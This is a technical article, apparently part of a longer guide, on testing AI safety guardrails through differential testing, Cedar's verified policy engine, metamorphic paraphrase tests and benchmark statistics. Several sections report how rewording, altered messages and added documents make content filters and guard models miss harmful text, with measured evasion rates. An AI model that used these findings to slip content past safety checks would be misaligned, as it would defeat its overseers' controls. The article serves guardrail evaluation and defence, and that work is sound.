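Invariants can show that a verdict is consistent, but rarely that it is correct. A second implementation of the same specification can sometimes serve as an oracle for correctness. The article *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) explains the idea with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Nobody could work out by hand what every program should output, so Csmith's developers compile each one with two compilers and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

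The same method works when developers rewrite a guardrail in a faster language. They can run the old and new versions on every generated text and check that the verdicts match. A person then has to review only the disagreements, to determine which version is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because both versions may contain the same mistake, such as a gap in a copied pattern list.

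Developers can also use real traffic instead of generated inputs. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes an authorization engine that Amazon engineers wrote in Dafny, a language built for verification. To make its specification match the existing system's behaviour, they eventually compared it against 10^15 samples from production. Few guardrails see that much traffic, but developers can still use recorded requests to compare the old and new versions during an upgrade. The existing system is an imperfect oracle, though, because a new version that matches it exactly also reproduces its mistakes.

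### Cedar, a rule engine with proofs

The best-documented use of these methods on a component that now guards agents is Cedar, a language for authorization policies from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (such as a user) to perform an action on a resource under stated conditions. The engine combines the policies by a fixed rule:

allow ⇔ at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy applies

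Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, uses Cedar to control tool calls. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools. Once an administrator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks everything by default and evaluates each request, including its arguments, against the Cedar policies. The list of tools it gives the agent omits any that the policies would always deny. The feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

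*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how the developers tested the engine. They wrote it twice, once in Rust for production and once as a model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The model has 1,673 lines, plus 5,714 lines of proofs. The Rust code has 15,693 lines, but it includes a parser, which the model lacks.

The developers proved seven properties of the model, including that the engine denies any request that satisfies a "forbid" policy, that it denies any request that no policy permits, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result, and that every function terminates. While working on the proofs, they found four bugs, all in the validator, the component that checks a policy for errors before anyone uses it. One bug made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed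 it because it was extremely unlikely to generate such an input.

These proofs cover the Lean model, and AWS runs the Rust code. The developers connect the two by differential testing, in which they generate millions of policies, requests and sets of data and check that both versions agree. For parts without a model they test invariants directly. Together these tests found 21 bugs:

| Test | What each run checks | Bugs found |
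|---|---|---|
| Authorizer | Rust and Lean reach the same decision | 6 |
| Validator | Rust and Lean agree on whether a policy is valid | 4 |
| Parser round trip | Printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy | 6 |
| Formatter round trip | The same holds after automatic reformatting | 2 |
| Validation soundness | A policy that passes the validator causes no type error | 3 |
| Parser safety | The parser survives random bytes | 0 |

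The test in the last row is the closest to a simple "does not crash" harness, and it found no bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues list a parser crash on certain malformed policies among the bugs their testing missed. Every bug the tests did find came from a comparison or a stated property, so a guardrail developer who fuzzes only for crashes may be leaving out the more productive tests.

Some of the bugs could also occur in a text filter. For example, the two versions gave different lengths for the same string because one counted bytes and the other counted characters. The developers eventually dropped the length function from the language because they decided it would confuse users. Another bug was in the Lean model, which rejected a valid network address.

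Generating useful inputs took a lot of work. If the fuzzer generates a policy and a request independently, the policy usually refers to things that don't exist, and the run only exercises the error-handling code. Cedar's developers therefore first generate a schema (a list of the types and actions that exist), then data that fits it, then policies and requests that use the data. Even then, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7%. Line coverage had not revealed the problem because the earlier generator already executed every line of the code.

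Guardrail tests have a similar problem. Random bytes almost never contain a well-formed API key or a valid tool call, so an unaided fuzzer will spend most of its time on texts that match no rule. Good seed inputs help, as does a generator that builds conversations and tool calls from realistic parts.

The developers also list nine missed bugs. Three needed an input that the fuzzer did not generate or was very unlikely to. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically produce, and three were in functions that no harness called. The testing missed these bugs despite running every day for six hours per target. The agent with the weekly 300-second runs gets about one five-hundredth of that time per target, though its parsers may be much simpler.

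### Correct engine, wrong policy

Cedar's proofs and tests cover the engine, so they can't show that a particular policy does what its owner intended. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", then gives a policy with the condition `amount < 500`. The engine will correctly apply this policy and refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. Fuzzing the engine wouldn't reveal the mistake, but testing the policy with a $500 refund would. The mistake is harmless here, but the same one in a "forbid" policy could allow an amount that the owner meant to block.

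Administrators can also describe a policy in ordinary English and have a language model translate it into Cedar. AWS then runs a mathematical analysis that detects conflicts, impossible conditions, and policies that allow or deny everything. The condition `amount < 500` has none of these faults. AWS reports that the checks make translation significantly more accurate but gives no figure. *AutoCedar* (2026) gives figures for a separate system that also returns errors from Cedar's tools to the model. On 200 cases with a reference policy, a language model translating directly produced an equivalent policy 66.0% of the time, and the system raised this to 89.0%.

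A correct policy can also depend on unreliable information. One of AWS's examples permits bulk discounts for platinum customers, except on limited-edition products. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the product types come from the model's own tool call. If the model leaves "limited_edition" out of the list, the engine will apply the policy correctly and permit the discount, and the customer will receive it unless the discount tool checks the order itself.

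Cedar policies at the gateway can depend on a classifier. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes policies that take a score between 0 and 1 from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filter, and compare it with a threshold. Cedar's testing is good evidence that the engine makes this comparison correctly, but it provides no evidence that a harmful text will get a high score.

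### Fuzzing in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source collection of controls for agents, including a policy engine. In its release announcement, Microsoft (2026) reports more than 9,500 tests across all packages, with "continuous fuzzing through ClusterFuzzLite", a tool that runs fuzzers automatically as developers change the code. According to the *agent governance toolkit* README, there are seven fuzz targets, which cover policy, injection, sandboxing, trust and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools).

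Socket, a software security company, describes the project as using ClusterFuzzLite "across more than 9,500 tests", which could suggest thousands of fuzz tests. According to the README, there are seven, and the rest are presumably ordinary tests with hand-picked inputs. Seven well-designed targets could still be valuable, as Cedar's short table shows, but the number of targets and their subjects don't show what each harness checks. A target for "injection" might check that the detector can process any text without crashing, or that it flags a planted instruction, and these would support very different claims.

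Socket considers the intent classifier the hardest part of the toolkit to evaluate. The classifier has to distinguish legitimate tool calls from hijacked ones. When Socket wrote about the toolkit, Microsoft had published no independent validation of the classifier against real attacks, and no third party had audited it.

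## Testing whether verdicts survive rewording and added context

A fuzz harness can detect a crash by itself, but it can't check whether "allow" was the right verdict on a newly generated email. In metamorphic testing, the tester doesn't need to know the right verdict and instead compares the verdicts on an email and a faithful rewording of it. If they differ, at least one must be wrong.

Flipping random bits usually turns an email into gibberish, which has no clearly right verdict, so testers need alterations that keep the text readable. A language model often writes them. Coverage counters are also much less useful for testing a classifier. It does nearly the same arithmetic on every text, so the counters don't show whether an input came close to changing the verdict.

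### Relations between verdicts

Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. A metamorphic relation has the form:

R_i ⇒ R_o

If the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. Terragni's simplest example is squaring a number, where if x₁ = −x₂, then x₁² = x₂². A tester who doesn't know the square of 4,817 can still tell that a program is wrong if it returns different results for 4,817 and −4,817. The tester writes the relation once and can apply it to millions of generated inputs.

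For a guardrail G and a transformation T that preserves meaning, the basic relation is:

G(T(x)) = G(x)

If a guardrail blocks a harmful text, it should also block a reworded version of that text. If it allows the reworded version, it has missed an attack. Similarly, a guardrail that allows a harmless text should allow the reworded version, and blocking it is a false alarm. Testers who look only for missed attacks would not notice a guardrail that blocks anything phrased unusually.

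A similar relation applies to added context. If d is a harmless document with no bearing on whether x is harmful, then G(x + d) = G(x).

Testers can take relations from several sources. Terragni's group reviewed 1,024 papers on language processing and extracted 191 relations. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead derives its tests from the safety claims in a model's own documentation. It also mentions JailGuard, a defence that creates variants of each incoming prompt and treats widely differing responses as a sign of an attack.

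### A worked example with harmless sentences

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example of a guardrail breaking the mirror relation. The guardrail scores a chatbot's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and classes any score below 0.5 as unsafe. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safe score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" an unsafe score of 0.41.

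Both answers are polite refusals, so the verdict on the second is a false alarm. Pinneri and Louizos treat the two sentences as equivalent, although only the second implies that the conversation was unsafe. The difference doesn't matter here because neither refusal could harm anyone, but in other texts a difference of this size might change the correct verdict.

The study tested six guard models from three families: Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. A small language model wrote the answers and the paraphrases. Among answers that a guard model had confidently scored as safe (0.75 or more), fewer than 1% had any paraphrase that changed the verdict. Among answers confidently scored as unsafe (0.25 or less), between 36% and 75% had one. Some of these rates are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into the unsafe group, so the percentages are rough.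 The imbalance is still a concern because a text whose verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe" gets past the guard model.

### MTTM and its eleven relations

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, applied metamorphic testing to content moderation software, which filters abuse, spam and pornography on online platforms. To base their relations on what people do, they began with a pilot study of 2,000 messages in English and Chinese. Three annotators judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, and concluded that the senders of 121 had deliberately altered them to get past a filter. The researchers sorted these alterations into eleven kinds and wrote a relation for each, under which a filter that catches the original message should also catch the altered one.

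They tested commercial products from Google, Baidu and Huawei, and two academic models. For each system they used only toxic messages that it already caught, altered them automatically, and calculated an error-finding rate:

error-finding rate = altered messages that the system allowed / altered messages generated

The highest error rates were 83.9% for Google's product, 82.5% for Huawei's, just over 50% for Baidu's and 91.2% for the academic models. Each figure is for one relation and one type of content, and rates varied widely. Google's abuse filter had rates from 19.4% to 83.9% on ten of the relations. No system made any errors on the remaining relation, though it came from a single message in the pilot study. Wang and colleagues think the commercial products generally did better than the academic models because the products have rules that undo some alterations before the classifier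 runs. The products may have changed a good deal since 2023.

### The audio successor

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, did the same for recorded speech. They derived 14 relations from a pilot study of 2,000 clips, 1,603 of which passed the annotators' checks, and tested five commercial products and an academic model. The abstract gives error-finding rates of "up to" 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for Assembly AI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. According to the results section, these are averages, and rates for single relations reached 100%. The averages are therefore not comparable with the 83.9% maximum for Google's text filter.

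Some of the samples were small. Each test began with 100 clips, but only the clips that the product caught were altered, and in one case it caught only 33. It is also unclear whether the transcription or the filter failed, because most of the products seem to convert speech to text and then filter the text.

### Harmless documents that change the verdict

The text that reaches an agent's guardrail often contains more than the user's request. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the user's question before passing both to the model. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding harmless documents changes a guardrail's verdict. They argue that it should not, because a harmful question is still harmful with encyclopedia articles next to it.

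They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general-purpose models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which they instructed to act as guardrails. The experiment had four steps:

1. They collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks.
2. For each question, a keyword search selected five passages from English Wikipedia.
3. Each guardrail judged the question alone and then together with the passages.
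4. Eight language models answered the questions with the passages included, which produced 54,179 answers. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once beside the bare question and once beside the question with its passages.

The answer was identical both times in the fourth step, so only the surrounding text could have caused a change. The guardrails also ran at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. The researchers measured a flip rate, the share of cases in which the two verdicts differed:

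| | Judging questions | Judging answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, lowest to highest | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of flips from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The 72% relies on the benchmarks' labels. The answers had no labels, so the researchers judged 150 flips by hand to get the 64%.

The guardrails ranked differently in the two tasks. Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate on questions, at 24%, but was the steadiest of the three Llama Guards on answers. gpt-oss-20B was second steadiest on questions and least steady on answers. So a developer who has tested a guardrail on user input can't assume it will be equally steady on output.

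She and her colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time. A single passage caused many flips, and adding more, up to ten, caused few others, so length is unlikely to be the main cause. Random passages produced fewer flips than relevant ones for most guardrails, but more for Llama Guard 4 when it judged questions. A different search method lowered most of the flip rates but didn't eliminate the problem. When the guardrails judged answers, their flip rates also depended on which language model had written the answers, with no consistent pattern.

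The researchers tested 1,569 harmless questions from two benchmarks of requests that filters tend to block by mistake. Adding encyclopedia text changed about 14% of the guardrails' verdicts. Surprisingly, only a third of these changes were for the worse, and most corrected false alarms. The researchers infer that encyclopedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe", which helps with harmless questions and hurts with harmful ones.

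Two simple remedies did little. Having gpt-oss-120B reason longer before its verdict reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 on answers. The smaller model often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents lowered the flip rate of all five on answers and of three on questions. But on questions, it increased the share of flips that were for the worse in four of the five. The study used only Wikipedia, so documents an office assistant retrieves, such as contracts and emails, might have a larger or smaller effect.

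### Why a flip rate is not an error rate

A flip shows that one of two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. Let a be the share of all cases in which the verdict goes from right to wrong, and b the share in which it goes from wrong to right. With two possible verdicts and a correct answer that stays the same:

flip rate = a + b

change in error rate = a − b

When documents were added to the prompt, Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of harmful questions, and about 90% of those changes were from correct to wrong. This means about 21.6% of its verdicts became wrong and about 2.4% became correct, so it missed roughly 19 percentage points more of the harmful questions. On harmless questions, the guardrails as a group had more verdicts become correct than become wrong, so their error rate fell even though their flip rate was slightly higher.

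The flip rate also excludes every case where both verdicts are wrong, so a guardrail that blocks everything has a flip rate of zero. MTTM has the same gap, because it leaves out any message that the filter missed from the start. On spam, Huawei's product had an error-finding rate of 0% for three of the relations, but it had already missed 71% of the original spam messages.

Training a guardrail to be consistent can make it too lenient. Pinneri and Louizos trained each model to give all paraphrases of an answer their average score. Verdicts flipped much less often, but mostly because scores drifted upwards until the models called nearly everything safe, and accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell by about one point. A more cautious target score reduced flips and raised accuracy by two to three points on average.

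They also report that temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores more or less extreme, cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on borderline answers from 50% to 3%. But it leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change any verdict. The flip rate fell only because scaling changed which answers counted as borderline.

### Cases in which the verdict should change

She and her colleagues could assume that the added documents had no bearing on the verdict, but context often matters for an agent's actions. Restarting a server may be fine on an ordinary evening but a serious mistake during a backup. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) contains 24 cases in which one new fact makes a previously safe action unsafe, and rates nine of them as potentially catastrophic. Two of the guardrails in its experiments, a pattern filter and Llama Guard 4, receive only the proposed action and not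 the new fact, so they can be consistent and still be wrong in one of the two situations.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) builds tests for such dependence on context. Its reviewers first judge each input separately, and only then check whether the two judgments should differ. One test combines two photographs of a lifting sling with two requests, one to lift a load and one to give a lesson without a load. Only the first photograph shows that the sling is damaged. Let f be 1 if a combination carries the risk in question and 0 if it doesn't, with the photograph as the first index and the request as the second:

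Δ = (f₀₀ − f₀₁) − (f₁₀ − f₁₁) = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1

A nonzero Δ means that the request affects the risk differently for the two photographs. A guardrail that reacted only to the word "lift" would produce a Δ of zero, so the test would expose it. These tests need human judgment for every set of inputs, so they lose much of the reduction in human effort that makes metamorphic testing attractive.

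### Whether the meaning survived

The basic relation applies only if the transformation preserves meaning. When it doesn't, a changed verdict may be correct and the test raises a false alarm. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 relations for ordinary language tasks, and 18% failed on average. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 62% of 967 failures checked by hand were real faults (Terragni's later article gives the sample size as 937). If the same proportion held for all the failures, about 11% of the tests would have revealed real faults. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Tests with labelled data found more faults overall, though the metamorphic tests found some that those tests missed.

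If an alteration accidentally makes a harmful sentence harmless, the verdict is likely to change, and the test will wrongly count this as a failure. These faulty alterations therefore tend to be concentrated among the reported failures. A check on a random sample of all the altered texts can find few of them even when many of the reported failures are spurious.

The MTTM researchers asked two annotators to rate the toxicity of 1,100 altered messages on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators saw one message at a time, without its counterpart, and the average rating was 4.51. Asking about toxicity rather than general similarity is sensible because toxicity determines the verdict. But the average includes messages that the filters caught, so it doesn't show how many of the messages they missed were no longer toxic. The audio study used a similar check on 2,000 pairs of clips, with an average of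 4.91.

Pinneri and Louizos used the same small language model to write the paraphrases and to decide whether they kept the original meaning. They report that the model achieved over 90% precision on a standard set of sentence pairs with human ratings, but this requires a strict setting at which it accepts only about 7% of the true paraphrases. Without that setting, precision was 64%, so about a third of the pairs it accepted did not meet the benchmark's standard for near-equivalence. They describe the strict step as optional, so it is hard to know how many of the flipped verdicts come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. They also used two small sets of sentences that people had written and checked, but these cover only refusals and expressions of agreement.

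*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used better checks. Each paraphrase went through two stages of automatic verification, and human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs. Agreement that both questions asked exactly the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across datasets. Questions with factual answers are probably easier to compare than threats or insults, whose tone can be part of the harm.

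### Many variants of one text

Suppose a tester takes 100 blocked texts, makes ten variants of each, and finds that the guardrail allows 50 of the 1,000 variants. MTTM's error-finding rate would be 5%, whether the 50 failures came from 50 different texts or from only five. If they came from five, the tester may have found a few weaknesses and counted each one ten times. Variants of the same text are not independent, so a margin of error calculated for 1,000 separate texts would be far too narrow.

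Pinneri and Louizos avoid this by counting each original once, as a failure if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict. By that measure, the same results would give a failure rate of either 50% or 5%. However, the rate depends on how many variants the tester tries. If each paraphrase independently has a 2% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of n does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10% for five paraphrases and 26% for fifteen. Two guardrails are therefore comparable only if both were tested on the same number of variants, and reporting both rates is more informative than reporting either alone.

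The choice of starting texts also matters. *Open, Closed and Broken*, a March 2026 fuzzing study by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that results varied widely by model and keyword.

### Retraining on the failures

The MTTM researchers also used misclassified messages to improve a filter. They trained an abuse detector on a public dataset, collected 300 altered messages that it misclassified, added these to the training data with the correct labels, and retrained it. Retraining reduced the error-finding rates for individual relations from between 12.0% and 76.2% to at most 5.9%. Accuracy on the original test data fell only slightly, from 91.5% to 91.2%.

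This is a cheap and useful repair, but the researchers tested the new detector with the same relations that had produced the 300 examples. The result shows that the detector learned to handle those kinds of alteration. It doesn't show how the detector would cope with a twelfth kind, and people who want to get past a filter can invent one. (Guardrails can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts that nobody has altered.)

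The audio study has the same limitation, and retraining worked less well than the abstract's "nearly 0%" suggests. One alteration still made the retrained model miss 40% of insulting clips, down from 100%. On harmless clips, errors rose by 5 to 7.5 percentage points for five of the twelve alterations listed and fell for one. A developer who retrained a guardrail this way and checked only for missed attacks would not see the new false alarms.

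A fairer test would train on some kinds of alteration and evaluate only on others. Pinneri and Louizos came close to this by testing their retrained models on four writing styles that were absent from the training data. Of the 18 flip rates they measured, one for each of six models at three levels of confidence, 14 fell after retraining and four rose. Training for consistency made the larger Granite Guardian model less consistent on answers it had confidently scored as safe, where its flip rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

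## Measuring detection accuracy

A guardrail can give the same verdict on every paraphrase of an email and be wrong each time. To measure how often it is right, a tester needs a detection benchmark, which consists of labelled inputs and a procedure for scoring the guardrail's verdicts. Some of the many choices in that procedure can change the score by twenty points or more.

### From labelled prompts to a score

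The comparison that Artificial Analysis published with NVIDIA in June 2026 is a useful example because it documents almost every step. The testers took 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699, some synthetic and some written by people. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. The other 450 came from XSTest, a hand-written set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

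The testers used the labels that came with the datasets and dropped any prompts without a usable label. They scored only verdicts on prompts and left the field for a chatbot's answer empty. The scores therefore don't cover tool results or proposed actions. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks should include tool calls and longer conversations.

Artificial Analysis used the developer's own prompt template where one existed. But gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma judge text against a policy that the user supplies, so the testers had to write one for each. The Granite Guardian policy instructs the model to flag jailbreak attempts, which the other two policies don't mention. This difference might affect results on ToxicChat, whose annotators labelled jailbreaks as well as toxicity. The ShieldGemma policy also covers more than the four categories that Google advertises for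 the model.

The choice of template can greatly affect a guardrail model's measured accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guardrail models with seven templates each. Accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point for Qwen3Guard-8B, but ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% for ShieldGemma-2B. ShieldGemma's own template gave 63.2%, and its highest accuracy came with a template meant for another product.

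A program then has to parse each answer into "safe" or "unsafe". Models may return a word, a yes-or-no score or a longer text, and occasionally the program finds no verdict. Young reports in one place that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B allowed 12.5% of harmful prompts, and in another that it caught 49.9%. The remaining 37.6% were probably answers without a readable verdict. The model's miss rate is 12.5% if those answers count as blocks and 50.1% if they count as misses.

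If the guardrail returns a number instead of a word, the tester also has to choose a threshold before counting right and wrong verdicts and calculating a metric. Because so many steps affect the result, the company Mozilla.ai restricts which scores can be ranked together in its guardrail library, any-guardrail. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness.

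### What F1 hides

Artificial Analysis ranks guardrails by F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The second form shows the problem with the metric. FP and FN are simply added together, so the score doesn't reveal which of them is larger. Suppose two guardrails each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless emails:

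| | Harmful emails missed | Harmless emails flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 0.89 |
| Guardrail B | 0 | 25 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |

Guardrail A lets a fifth of the attacks through and guardrail B stops a quarter of legitimate email, yet their F1 scores are equal. For comparison, a useless guardrail that flags all 200 emails has an F1 of 0.67.

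Mozilla.ai's measurements contain a real case. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B has an F1 of 0.82 according to *Nemotron Content Safety*, and the model WildGuard has almost the same according to *wild guard*. But on the harmless prompts in XSTest, the NVIDIA model has a false positive rate of 26% and WildGuard 1.2%. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the NVIDIA model's rate is 67%. (Mozilla.ai's library treats an unreadable answer as a block, which may account for part of this.)

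HiveTrace runs a leaderboard of guardrails, and its *Methodology* scores each one by the harmonic mean of the share of harmless inputs it allows and the share of harmful inputs it catches. Guardrail A would still get 0.89, but guardrail B would get 0.86. Unlike F1, this score doesn't depend on how many harmful inputs the dataset contains. Because it is still one number for two kinds of error, HiveTrace calculates the two error rates separately and combines them only in the last step.

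Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and specificity next to F1. It presents the scores as charts and concludes in general terms that some models catch more harmful prompts but block more harmless ones, that others do the reverse, and that no single guardrail is best for every product. The headline figure is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets, with each dataset weighted equally, so the 450 hand-written prompts in XSTest count as much as the 5,083 real ones in ToxicChat.

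The partnership with NVIDIA calls for some caution because several of the company's models are in the ranking. One of them, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026, the same month as the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used, so others can repeat most of the work.

### When attacks are rare

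In most benchmarks a large share of the inputs are harmful, but in an agent's real traffic the share may be tiny. Suppose a guardrail checks 10,000 tool results a day, of which 10 contain planted instructions. It has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, which would look excellent in a benchmark:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 200) ≈ 4.5%

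Only about one alarm in 22 is real. In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the base rate (the share of traffic that is harmful), then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When π is very small, precision depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the recall r. Raising the recall from 95% to 100% would add an average of one true alarm every two days and barely change the precision. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

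The effect of 200 false alarms a day depends on how the guardrail handles flagged documents. If it blocks them, the agent cannot use 200 harmless documents a day and may fail at tasks that need them. If it asks the user to confirm each one, the user sees about 21 false alarms for every real attack and may soon approve every request without reading it.

F1 changes with the base rate too. The guardrail in this example would have an F1 of 0.96 on a benchmark where half of the inputs are harmful, 0.86 on one where 7% are, as in ToxicChat, and 0.09 on the agent's traffic. Readers can't calculate the last figure from the first without knowing the recall and the false positive rate separately, which is a good reason to publish both.

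A detector's false positive rate depends on which harmless inputs it is tested on. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a new detector, HERALD, on seven sets of ordinary harmless prompts, with four underlying models. On average, HERALD wrongly flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of the prompts. It flagged none of the programming or arithmetic problems, but 2.9% to 6.1% of the general instructions in a set called Alpaca. The average would therefore overstate the false positive rate for an agent that only writes code and understate it for an office assistant.

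### Moving the threshold

The following figures are invented, but they show the typical effect of moving a classifier's threshold. They use the same 10,000 tool results, with scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful):

| Flag if the score is at least | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 6% | 0.2 | 599 | 1.6% |
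| 0.5 | 95% | 2% | 0.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.3% | 2 | 30 | 21% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 170 false alarms a day and lets through one or two more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. It probably is for an agent that summarises news, but it may not be for one that can transfer money.

Some benchmarks avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how a guardrail performs at the threshold it uses when deployed. OpenAI's evaluation tool also reports the precision at given levels of recall, which is closer to what a developer has to decide.

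Testers can also inflate a score by choosing the threshold after they have seen the test labels. *GuardNet* (2026) ranks detectors by the best F1 that any threshold achieves on 200 test prompts. One detector's threshold was set at 0.65 using separate data, but its best F1 on the test prompts, 0.714, came from a threshold of 0.80. Developers can't choose a threshold this way for future traffic, because they don't have the labels. The 200 prompts come from JailbreakBench, where half are harmful, so a program that flags every prompt would get an F1 of 0.667, only slightly below the detector's best score.

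### How much 400 items can show

Suppose a guardrail gets 360 out of 400 items right, a score of 90%. With a different 400 items of the same kind, the score would have been slightly different. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/400) ≈ 0.90 ± 0.03

The true accuracy on items of this kind is probably between 87% and 93%. If half of the 400 items are harmful, only 200 count toward recall, and a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

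Measuring rare errors takes larger samples. If a guardrail makes no mistakes on n harmless items, the upper end of the 95% interval for its false positive rate is roughly 3/n. In the earlier example, half of the alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Showing that the rate is below that level takes about 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

When two guardrails judge the same items, overlapping intervals don't prove that they are equally good. Young uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the items where exactly one of the two is right. If b and c are the numbers of items that only the first and only the second gets right, then:

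χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose one guardrail scores 3 percentage points higher than another on 400 items, a difference of 12 items. If b is 20 and c is 8, χ² is 5.1 and the difference is probably real. If b is 60 and c is 48, χ² is only 1.3, and chance could easily explain the difference.

These calculations account only for sampling error. They rely on the test items resembling the traffic the guardrail will face and on the labels being correct, and neither is a safe assumption.

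### Ten guardrail models and 145 new prompts

Young's November 2025 study compared ten guardrail models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI on 1,445 English prompts. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the study added 145 new ones, mostly harmful requests in professional or sympathetic wording. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3% (confidence interval 83.4% to 87.1%), followed by WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%.

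About 65% of the prompts were harmful, so a program that blocks everything would be 64.7% accurate. Seven of the ten models were less accurate than that, although most of them blocked far fewer harmless prompts.

The study's best-known result is for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Young sometimes writes this as "57.2%", but the relative drop is 63%. Young suggests that the model may have seen the public prompts in training (contamination), but adds that the data can't prove it.

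Part of the reported gap has a simpler cause. Only 10 of the new prompts were harmless, compared with 500 of the public ones. Most of the models recognise harmless prompts well, so their accuracy falls on any set that contains few of them. The study's totals allow a rough calculation of recall alone, which removes this effect. The results are ranges because the study doesn't give the number of correct verdicts on the 10 harmless prompts:

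| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported gap of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The model caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard-8B's drop is real and roughly as large as reported.

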